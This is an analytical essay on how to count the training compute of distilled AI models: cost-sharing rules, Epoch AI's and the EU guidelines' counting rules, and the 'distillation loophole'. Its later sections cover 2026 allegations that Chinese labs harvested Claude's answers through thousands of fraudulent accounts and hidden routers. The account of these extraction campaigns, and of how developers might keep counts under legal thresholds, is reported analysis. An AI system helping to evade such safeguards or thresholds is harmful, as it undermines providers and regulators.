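No rule that treats similar students alike can pass both of the first two tests. If n students have identical needs and their shares add up to T, each share must be T/n, so adding a student changes every share. A seventh student of R1 would cut the 7B student's total from 1.34 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP and lengthen its lag by about two weeks, even though the 7B model itself would not have changed.

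Under an equal split or the Shapley value, a student's share of its teacher's compute can only fall over time, so an estimate that uses either method needs a date. For the Shapley value, this follows from a proof cited by Sonmez (2014) in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*, which shows that nobody loses when another party joins a type of problem called a convex game. Airport problems are convex games if they are expressed as what each party saves by sharing. Freezing each share at release would keep it from changing, but the shares would then add up to more than T. The first six students of R1 would keep T/6 each and a seventh would get T/7, for a total of 114% of T.

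Under the equal split, a developer can easily lower a student's count by releasing more students. DeepSeek could train ten more 1.5B students on its existing samples for about 10²¹ FLOP. That would cut the 7B student's share from T/6 to T/16, a reduction of 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than 350 times the compute used to train the extra students. The airport version is harder to exploit. If needs are proportional to size, the same ten students would reduce the 7B student's share by 12%, compared with 62.5% under the equal split, because they would share only the first 2.1% of T. Share by use has a different weakness, since a developer can halve a student's share by having the teacher write twice as much text for other people.

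Dividing payments for training data by Shapley value has a closely related weakness. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, in a broad class of data markets, a seller who copies its data and poses as two sellers never receives less and may receive more. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) adds that no payment rule can both give every registered seller its exact Shapley value and stop sellers from profiting by splitting into several identities.

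When a teacher's compute T is divided equally among its students, a developer that releases more students increases their combined share of T but reduces the share assigned to each one. If two developers each have one student of the same teacher, each student is assigned T/2. If one of the developers instead releases k students, every student is assigned T/(k + 1). Estimates of a model's lag use only that model's share.

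One remedy is to treat each developer as a single party and count its whole share toward every student it releases. A developer would then gain nothing by releasing extra students, although it could still register more companies to be counted as several parties. Bahel and Trudeau (2013) describe a family of cost-sharing rules under which parties cannot lower their payments by splitting or merging their demands. But a rule that prevents a developer from lowering its combined share can still let it lower the compute counted for one model.

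On the last test, public data, the equal split can't be calculated exactly for R1. Its weights are open, so n includes students that DeepSeek had nothing to do with. The later version of s1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra both trained on R1's text, which brings n to eight and lowers the equal share to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and there are certainly other students. For a closed teacher, outsiders usually know neither n nor T. The rule that counts none of the teacher's compute needs only the student's own records, but a developer could abuse it by moving most of its compute into an uncounted teacher, as Casper and colleagues warn.

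Splitting T is most useful for adding up compute across many models, because shares that add up to T count the teacher only once. It is much harder to defend when estimating the lag of a single model, because releasing a sibling doesn't change what the 7B student can do or what a developer would need to build it from scratch. Estimators also don't split the compute of base models. They count the pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B in full toward R1's 32B student, even though s1 started from a version of the same model. It would be inconsistent to count all of Qwen2.5's compute and only a sixth of R1's. For a lag estimate, student-only and cumulative compute already bound the student's counterfactual compute, and an equal split only adds a number between them that depends on how many siblings the student has.

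## Counting rules used by databases, regulators and researchers

The main published rules count each item of compute in full or leave it out, and none divides a teacher's compute among its students. They differ in which of four items they count: base-model training (B), fine-tuning (F), generation (G) and teacher training (T). Most leave out T. They disagree more about G, and some also leave out B when the base model was free to download.

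### Epoch AI's database

The training-compute column in Epoch AI's database includes the compute used to pretrain any base model used as a component. Fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Epoch AI classes training as fine-tuning if the developers describe it that way, or if they clearly trained a pretrained model further in a distinct phase. For the 70B model distilled from R1, the training-compute column would include Llama's pretraining, about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the fine-tuning column would hold DeepSeek's 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

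R1's weights never became part of that student, so R1 is not a component and its training compute does not count toward the student's total. Epoch AI's two main methods use chip time or count the operations in the training run, and neither has a step for adding the compute a teacher used to generate training text. The omission hardly matters for R1's students, but it would lower the recorded figure for Microsoft's phi-4 by a fifth, because generating its synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining.

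Epoch AI's fallback method infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. The estimate is roughly the compute a typical model would need to reach those scores, which is close to counterfactual compute. Help from a teacher raises a model's scores and therefore its estimated compute. If an analyst counts an open student's operations but estimates the closed frontier models' compute from their scores, only the closed models' figures include the effect of teachers, and the open model's lag looks too long. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model, so an analyst can filter these estimates out.

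### Formulas in research papers

Researchers who compare training methods often count less than Epoch AI does. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of how well small models work out which person or thing a name refers to, gives the compute of a training run as

C = 6 × Nₛ × D + 2 × Nₜ × D + 2 × Nₛ × D_gen

Here Nₛ and Nₜ are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, D is the number of tokens in the training pass, and D_gen is the number of tokens the student generates. The second term applies only to distillation, where the teacher scores every training sequence. The third applies only when the student learns from its own text, as in on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a prompt counts once for each answer the student writes.

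The formula leaves out the compute used to train the student's base model and the teacher, so it gives marginal compute. In the scheme of Busbridge and colleagues, this is the case where the teacher already exists or its developer also wants to run it as a product. Marginal compute is a fair way to compare two methods of training the same base model, because the base model's compute, B, is the same for both. It cannot be used to place a model on a timeline of frontier compute, because it omits nearly all of the training.

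*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a counterfactual measure called "adjusted compute", the amount needed to train a model from scratch to the performance that the actual model reached by reusing earlier ones. The ratio of adjusted to actual compute measures the value of the reuse, and a ratio above 1 means that it helped. The ratio depends on how much of the training it covers. For the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter model, it was at least 10 for the distillation stage alone. For all of the model's training, it was below about 1.03, if RL could have matched the teacher.

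### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The law then treats it as a model with systemic risk, so its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. One of the explanatory recitals at the start of the Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of cumulative training compute, but it doesn't settle how to count a teacher model's compute.

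The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) settle whether a teacher model's compute counts. As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and an annex lists specific inclusions and exclusions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

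| Compute | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training the model's own weights | Yes |
| Training any earlier weights that the model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
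| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |

The EU count is therefore B + F + G, with G limited to private data. Although the Act uses the word "cumulative", this count is much closer to student-only compute than to cumulative compute as defined earlier. The Commission includes discarded samples, as recommended above for R1's rejected answers. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count.

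Under these rules, an earlier model's training compute counts in full if the student inherits its weights and not at all if the student only learns from its outputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from the 405B model's weights, so all of that compute counts toward Nvidia's model and puts it well over the threshold. Shirgaonkar and colleagues used the same 405B model to teach the 8B version of Llama 3.1, so none of the teacher's training compute counts toward that student. A developer who wants a low count therefore has a reason to distill into fresh weights rather than shrink the teacher.

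The annex describes generation in terms of synthetic data, which fits a teacher that writes text. It is less clear about a teacher that only provides probabilities or grades the student's own answers. The teacher's forward passes in these cases improve the student and are not part of training the teacher, so the general rule seems to include them.

The exemption for public data creates another way to lower a count. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training a model and a quarter as much on generating its data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold. If the developer published the data, the total would apparently fall back to 9 × 10²⁴, even though the model would be the same. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That reason applies to text collected from the web,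 but not to text the developer generated itself.

The Commission gives no reason for exempting parent models. One likely reason is that a company using another company's model as a teacher usually cannot find out how much compute went into training it. Another is that the developer of a teacher above 10²⁵ FLOP already has obligations of its own if the model is on the EU market. The exemption fits poorly with the general rule, which would otherwise count R1's training compute because that training clearly contributed to its students' capabilities.

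The overall design, in which compute counts unless an exclusion applies, resembles advice from outside experts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, with exclusions based on clear criteria. They favoured compute as a measure because regulators can estimate it before a model is released and outsiders can check it. But they warned that synthetic data and reasoning during use are weakening the link between pretraining compute and ability. They thought a threshold would work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and less well for tracking a fixed level of capability as algorithms improve. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

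### A law firm's contrary reading

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that under the guidelines, the count for a distilled model must include the FLOP used to create the original. The post cites no paragraph for this claim, which contradicts the annex's exemption for parent models.

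The confusion likely comes from the separate question of when two models count as one. The European Commission notes that distillation, quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it defines "model" broadly. Everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run is part of that model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. A quantized version of a model above the threshold therefore counts as the same model and carries the same obligations, without anyone adding up its FLOP again.

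A distilled version could be treated the same way if the same company made it and it counts as further development of the teacher. That is plausible for a student that starts from part of the teacher's weights, but doubtful for one with its own pretraining run, because the Commission's scheme treats a large pretraining run as the start of a new lifecycle. R1's students are even harder to count as versions of R1, because they started from base models that Alibaba and Meta had pretrained.

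The broad definition does not cover student models made by other companies. Different rules apply when another company modifies a model, and a company that trains its own weights on a teacher's text has not modified the teacher. DLA Piper's summary is therefore roughly right about the legal status of some in-house variants, but wrong as a general rule for counting FLOP.

### From the draft to the final text

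Three months earlier, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had published a draft titled *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). Under this draft, developers would have counted training activities and activities that fed directly into training, such as synthetic data generation. Casper and colleagues cite the draft in support of counting a teacher's compute, but that reading is an inference, because the draft doesn't use the words "distillation" or "teacher".

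The draft counts another model's training compute only when the new model takes over its weights, as in merging or initialization, though one could argue that a teacher's training feeds into its student's. For synthetic data, the draft mentions only the compute used to generate the data. The final text rules out Casper and colleagues' reading.

| Point | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
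|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data generation | Counts, with no exemption for public data | Counts only if the data is not public |
| Teacher's training | Not addressed | Exempt |
| Compute that indicates a general-purpose model | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% are valid | Estimates must be accurate to within 30% |
| Test for companies that modify a model | A third of a fixed threshold | A third of the original model's training compute |

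The change in the last row affects R1's 70B student. DeepSeek made that student by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model, which makes DeepSeek a "downstream modifier" in EU terms. A modifier takes on a developer's obligations only if it changes the model significantly, and both the draft and the final text use compute as an indicator of that. DeepSeek's fine-tuning took 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which exceeds the draft's threshold of about 3 × 10²¹. Under the final text, the threshold for this student is a third of Llama's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.1 × 10²⁴, more than 450 times what DeepSeek used.

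Counting the teacher's training compute, T, as part of the modification would reverse that result. All six students would exceed the one-third line, which none of them comes close to without T. R1's training took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 56% of the compute used to pretrain the 70B student's base model. The percentage is higher for the other five students, whose base models took less compute.

Distillation also shows that compute can be a poor test of whether a model has changed significantly. DLA Piper's lawyers write on Technology's Legal Edge that they have seen fine-tuning materially change a model's abilities with far less than a third of its original compute. The 32B model distilled from R1 supports their point. Its fine-tuning took less than 0.1% of the base model's compute, yet it scores far higher in mathematics than Alibaba's own chat version of the same base model. The one-third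 threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find such a change significant.

It is unclear whether the Commission has revised the guidelines since. In an update on EU rules, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them 18 July 2026. That could refer to a new version, but the day and month match the original, so a mistake in the year seems more likely. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one by April. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Raising it would reduce regulators' workload but would not change which compute counts.

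### The "distillation loophole"

Casper and colleagues' first principle is that developers should report all the compute they use to develop a final system, including the compute used to train a teacher model. They call moving compute into an unreported teacher the "distillation loophole" and think any standard that leaves it open could have very limited effect.

They mainly criticize a 2024 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents large AI developers. By their account, the Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches of a project, so a developer could train a student without reporting its teacher's compute. They agree with the Forum on using reasonable estimates and excluding freely available resources.

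How much a developer could gain from the loophole is uncertain. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* puts the limit at roughly a factor of 10, on the grounds that distilled models can be up to 10 times smaller than their teachers. If that were right, a developer could train a teacher with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and make a student of similar ability with 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. But a model a tenth the size takes a tenth of the compute only if it trains on the same number of tokens, and small models often lose some of their teacher's ability. R1's 7B student took about a fifth as much compute as R1 and scores 22 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

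The loophole also matters less if the teacher is regulated. The teacher in this example is far above the threshold, so its developer already has to evaluate it if it is on the EU market. The student would leave a real gap in regulation only if the developer kept the teacher in-house or distillation removed the teacher's safeguards. In either case, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its FLOP count, but it has to notice the model first.

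Casper and colleagues propose counting the compute that a developer incurs through its own work, purchases and partnerships, which would close the loophole for only some teachers. A company that trains its own teacher would have to report the teacher's training compute, T. A company that buys answers from a rival's closed model would report the compute used to generate those answers, estimating it if necessary. The rule doesn't appear to require this company to report T, because it did not directly pay for the rival's training run.

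### Freely available teachers

Casper and colleagues would also exempt open resources that existed before a project began and that the developer obtained for free. One reason is the poor records mentioned earlier. They also argue that such resources already give everyone a certain level of capability with no effort. Anyone can download R1, so on this view a company that distills it has added only the work it did afterwards.

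Regulators may want to make an exception to this exemption when the developer itself openly released the resource, for example within the six months before the new project began. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model, declare it an open resource and leave its training out of the final count. The definition of "developer" includes companies with a formal partnership, so two partners could not avoid the exception by dividing the work.

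Under the proposal, the total for R1's 70B student varies greatly depending on who makes the student. Meta's base model is an open resource from another company, so the total never includes B.

| Who makes the student | What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider, using samples that someone else has published | F | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| An outsider, generating the samples with R1 | F + G | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
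| DeepSeek, treating V3-Base as an open resource | F + G + R1's training after V3-Base | About 6 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek, with the six-month exception | F + G + T | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

An outsider doesn't have to count the compute used to train R1. It could run the same fine-tuning on the same base model and get essentially the same student, but its count would be more than 500 times smaller than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek released V3-Base in December 2024, weeks before it released the students. If the exception let DeepSeek treat V3-Base as a pre-existing open resource, its count would exclude nearly all of T.

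A developer could also wait until the six months had passed. If DeepSeek had released R1 and begun work on the students seven months later, its count would have fallen to the outsider's 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The delay would set the developer back, because frontier training compute more than doubles in seven months at a growth rate of fivefold a year. But a developer that only wanted to keep a small model below a legal threshold might accept the delay.

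A law can also cover a model built on another model without adding up the compute used for both. Casper and colleagues list several American measures that depend on compute or cost, including California's SB 53, New York's A6453A and a 2025 federal export rule. They also describe SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which had one threshold for new models and a secondary one for further development of a model it already covered. A legislature could write a similar rule for distillation, covering any student of a covered teacher once the student's developer has used more than some smaller amount of compute. The regulator would need to know only whether the teacher is covered and the student's marginal compute. But the rule would have to name distillation explicitly, because a student can learn from a covered model without being a further development of it.

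### The 70B student under each rule

The table applies each rule to DeepSeek's 70B student, using the earlier estimates of B, F, G and T and assuming that the training samples are not public. The Frontier Model Forum's row follows Casper and colleagues' description, which makes clear that the rule excludes T and open resources but not whether it counts G.

| Rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ |
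|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | F, perhaps G | 4.5–6.3 × 10²¹ | Under 0.1% |
| Casper and colleagues, outsider | F + G | 6.3 × 10²¹ | Under 0.1% |
| Formula in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* | F + G | 6.3 × 10²¹ | Under 0.1% |
| Casper and colleagues, DeepSeek | F + G + T | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Epoch AI, both columns | B + F | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| EU, final guidelines | B + F + G | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
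| EU draft, as Casper and colleagues read it | B + F + G + T | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 98% |

The student can reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the teacher counts, and even then the estimates are too close to the threshold to settle whether it does. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama's pretraining, which leaves the full total 2% short. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives 6.6 × 10²⁴, which would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵. Both totals differ from the threshold by much less than the 30% error that the Commission allows. Without the teacher, adding 30% to the higher estimate would give only 8.6 × 10²⁴.

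Counting the teacher's compute could also put the student above the threshold while R1, the stronger model, stood at 35% of it. A regulator looking for the most advanced models would then examine the weaker one. This is a good reason for the EU to leave T out of a FLOP threshold, since adding two training runs does not make the student as capable as a model trained in one run of that size.

For a regulator, counting the teacher's compute matters only if it moves a model across a threshold, but a lag depends on the full ratio between a model's compute and the frontier's. Counting the teacher raises the total for R1's smallest student from 1.6 × 10²³ to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still far below 10²⁵, so the student's systemic-risk classification does not change, but the increase of more than 20 times would shorten its lag by almost two years.

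A regulator can also exempt open models because it wants to know what a particular developer added to the risk. Someone measuring a lag needs to count all the compute that produced the model's abilities, regardless of who paid for it or whether the weights were free. If an analyst adopted the exemption that Casper and colleagues propose, an outsider's copy of the 70B student would appear to have used a thousandth of the compute of the Llama model it started from, and its compute lag would be far too long.

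Finally, a legal count can be wrong in a single case without doing much damage. A developer above the EU threshold can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A lag estimate has no such correction, and the analyst has to apply the same rule to both the closed and the open model. Epoch AI's rule is the easiest in the table to apply to both, although it counts only the student's compute and so leaves out the teacher's contribution.

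## Counting when the teacher is undisclosed

DeepSeek named R1 as the teacher of its six student models and published R1's size, so an outsider can work out the compute under each counting rule. For many leading models, the developer names no teacher, but a rival claims that its own model was a teacher.

| Situation | Example | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed distillation | DeepSeek trains six students on R1's text and says so | The teacher, and its compute if its size and token count are public |
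| Alleged distillation | Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of training on answers from its Claude models | A number of exchanges, supplied by the accuser |
| Unintended exposure | DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data includes web pages with answers from OpenAI's models | Neither the exact teacher nor the amount of text |

A disclosed teacher may have an alleged teacher of its own. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained its model Inkling independently but started its fine-tuning with text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot trained that version of Kimi on Claude's answers, Claude is an indirect teacher of Inkling.

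### The allegations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House Select Committee on China about DeepSeek. The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid their origin, and that employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1's release.

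Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) went further and gave numbers. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It did not break down the accounts by company, except to say that Moonshot had used hundreds. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies. Neither report gives a count for the seventh, SenseTime.

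| Company | Exchanges, February statement | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None given | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
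| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ too much for a ranking. An exchange also isn't the same as a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved answers for training, but it claims only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of the answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

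Lawfare reports that Anthropic had given a lower figure for Alibaba in a letter to lawmakers, of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Both figures can be right if Alibaba's traffic then rose to about 2.2 million exchanges a day for the rest of June and July. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day.

In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. He added that the resulting models do not match the full abilities of the American ones, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory and called distillation "the core—not merely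 a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

Two details in CyberScoop's account of the advisory are questionable. It lists xAI's Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and "R3", which is probably a slip for V3. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, months after the original versions of both, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, for its Kimi models. But Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. Lambert also doubts the claim in *How distillation is used today*, because Fable 5 probably appeared too late to affect Kimi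 K3.

### Replies and checks

The day after the advisory, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Earlier in the summer, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (The News International, *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*). Inkling fits that description, although Moonshot releases Kimi's weights, which gives others a legal way to learn from it.

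The accused companies said much less. None of the three that Anthropic named in February replied to Fox News reporters for *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Liu (2026) wrote in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's letter by then either.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and other technical records, and says that unnamed industry partners corroborated some of its findings. It has described those records but not published them. With their advisory, the agencies became a second accuser, but it is unclear how far they relied on evidence from the AI companies.

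Even perfect access logs would show only that a company collected Claude's answers, because what it then did with them happened on its own machines. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the answers to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but an estimator would still need to know how many answers went into each model and at what stage. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill before the House of Representatives that would require official assessments of such campaigns and a public list of those responsible. These measures could identify who collected the text without showing how much a given model learned from it.

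DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It accepted that R1's base model, like others trained on the web, had learned from AI-written text already online. DeepSeek's account puts OpenAI's models in the bottom row of the first table, while OpenAI's account puts them in the middle row. DeepSeek has not released the training data that others would need to settle the question.

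In written testimony to the House committee, Yusuf Mahmood claimed that DeepSeek made R1 through a distillation attack and cited a DeepSeek paper on the company's use of external data. Mahmood reads too much into that paper, since external data can be ordinary web text and the teachers that *DeepSeek-R1* names are DeepSeek's own models.

### A bound on generation compute

The exchange counts are enough for a rough estimate of generation compute, G:

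G = exchanges × tokens per exchange × 2 × teacher's active parameters

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the OLMo 3 models, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The number of active parameters is a guess, because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. The low estimates below use 10,000 tokens and 200 billion active parameters, and the high estimates use 25,000 tokens and 1 trillion active parameters. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, serves as the example of a frontier training run.

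| Exchanges counted | G, low (FLOP) | G, high (FLOP) | High estimate as share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February (150,000) | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 0.0015% |
| Moonshot, February (3.4 million) | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²³ | 0.03% |
| MiniMax, February (13 million) | 5.2 × 10²² | 6.5 × 10²³ | 0.13% |
| Alibaba, May to July (151 million) | 6.0 × 10²³ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5% |

The high figures assume that every token takes the full amount of compute, although a provider can cache its work on text that recurs across requests. Even doubling the largest figure to allow for attention gives only 3% of a frontier run's compute. These bounds cover only the traffic that Anthropic observed, and the companies may also have used other providers or undetected accounts.

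G can be small relative to the teacher's training compute but not the student's. The flagship of Alibaba's Qwen3 family took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. For a model of that size, Alibaba's G would add between 12% and 157% to the training compute and shorten the compute lag by one to seven months.

T, the teacher's training compute, matters far more. If no teacher is counted, a model trained with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about 35 months behind Grok 4, assuming frontier compute grows fivefold a year. Counting a teacher that took as much compute to train as Grok 4 removes the whole lag. Nearly all of that difference therefore depends on whether a closed model's training compute should count toward an open model's total.

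It is more honest to give both totals, with and without T, and name the allegation that separates them than to combine them into one estimate. If an analyst thinks the allegation is 50% likely to be true, adding half of T gives a lag of about 5 months, while averaging the two possible lags, 35 months and zero, gives about 17. The answers differ because lag depends on the logarithm of compute, and neither is one of the two possible lags.

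Counting alleged teachers in full also quickly inflates the student's total. According to CyberScoop, the agencies list 18 American models that Moonshot distilled. At 10²⁶ FLOP each, they would add 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP to Kimi's total, more than three times the compute of Grok 4. Some of the 18 probably share a pretraining run, which should be counted only once, but outsiders do not know which ones.

### What a model's outputs reveal

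Text carries traces of the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right on 97.1% of new texts, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Identifying a student's teacher is harder, because the student wrote the text and the teacher only influenced it. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Who Taught You That?*, with students trained for tasks such as summarization and question answering. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence of the teacher, but grammatical patterns (the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech) were more informative. The researchers chose from a fixed list of candidates, and in a real case the true teacher may not be on the list.

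Error rates that sound low can still produce many false accusations. Suppose that 10 of 100 models learned from a certain teacher, and that a test catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It will flag about 14 models, and a third of them will be innocent. (These rates are invented for the illustration. Nobody has established such rates for the large commercial models in dispute.)

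Similar outputs have several other explanations. Two models may have been trained on the same chatbot answers from the web, data from the same supplier, or outputs from the same third model. A model can also pick up a teacher's habits indirectly, as Inkling might from Claude through Kimi. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. He is probably right that deliberate training makes this more likely, but a model calling itself Claude doesn't show which company collected the text or how much of it was used in training.

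If Anthropic's account of the forwarded requests is correct, someone testing "Kimi" through Moonshot's service could have been reading answers from Claude. Their resemblance to Claude's answers would then not be evidence about Kimi's training, and a benchmark score obtained that way would understate the open model's capability lag. Testers can avoid both problems by running the released weights on their own machines.

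### How much the data matters

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were meaningful and substantial, though the company could not quantify them precisely. In September, Anthropic added that distillation in its own research had brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It has not reported the size of those gains or which student models it used.

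Lambert's February analysis is more sceptical. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in OLMo 3's fine-tuning set. That much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not consider it a crucial factor, or one that would be easy to measure as a time gap between Chinese and American models.

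He dismisses the DeepSeek figure too quickly if his reason is volume. On his own assumptions, 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion from which R1's students learned so much. The *s1* model also gained a great deal from just 1,000 examples. The better argument for dismissing the figure is that those students had never learned to reason at length, while DeepSeek in 2026 already had strong reasoning models and its own RL, so it would probably learn less from the same text.

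The volumes have also grown since February. Anthropic's 14-day count for DeepSeek in July is 80 times the earlier one. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which is closer to the scale of pretraining than of fine-tuning.

In his later essay, Lambert argues that distillation is nonetheless becoming less important. He says its main use is to supply the first examples in a new area, such as research-level physics, where American companies are well ahead. The developer must then do a lot of RL on its own model's attempts, and it can't buy those from a rival. He also says that open projects have struggled to make the strongest models work as teachers, and that a smaller model often does better. If so, the training compute of the strongest suspected teacher may be the wrong T to add.

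*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that text from frontier models is a sample-efficient way to start a model reasoning, but that losing access to it would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the loss would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent labs and milder for big technology companies that have their own data.

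These predictions may soon be testable. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If Claude's answers were central to the Chinese companies' progress, their next models should fall further behind, most of all in agentic coding. A small change in the lag would support Lambert's view, though not decisively, since the companies could still use stored answers or switch to other teachers.

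Distillation from American models probably saves these companies time in particular areas, but the evidence published so far doesn't support the agencies' description of it as "core". Estimators have no good reason to add the compute from a closed model's full training run to Kimi's or Qwen's total, or to assume that distillation contributed nothing.

### Distillation inside closed laboratories

Closed developers have undisclosed teachers too. Anthropic says frontier labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Lambert believes Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus checkpoints. He also says frontier labs keep some models internal and use them to generate synthetic data.

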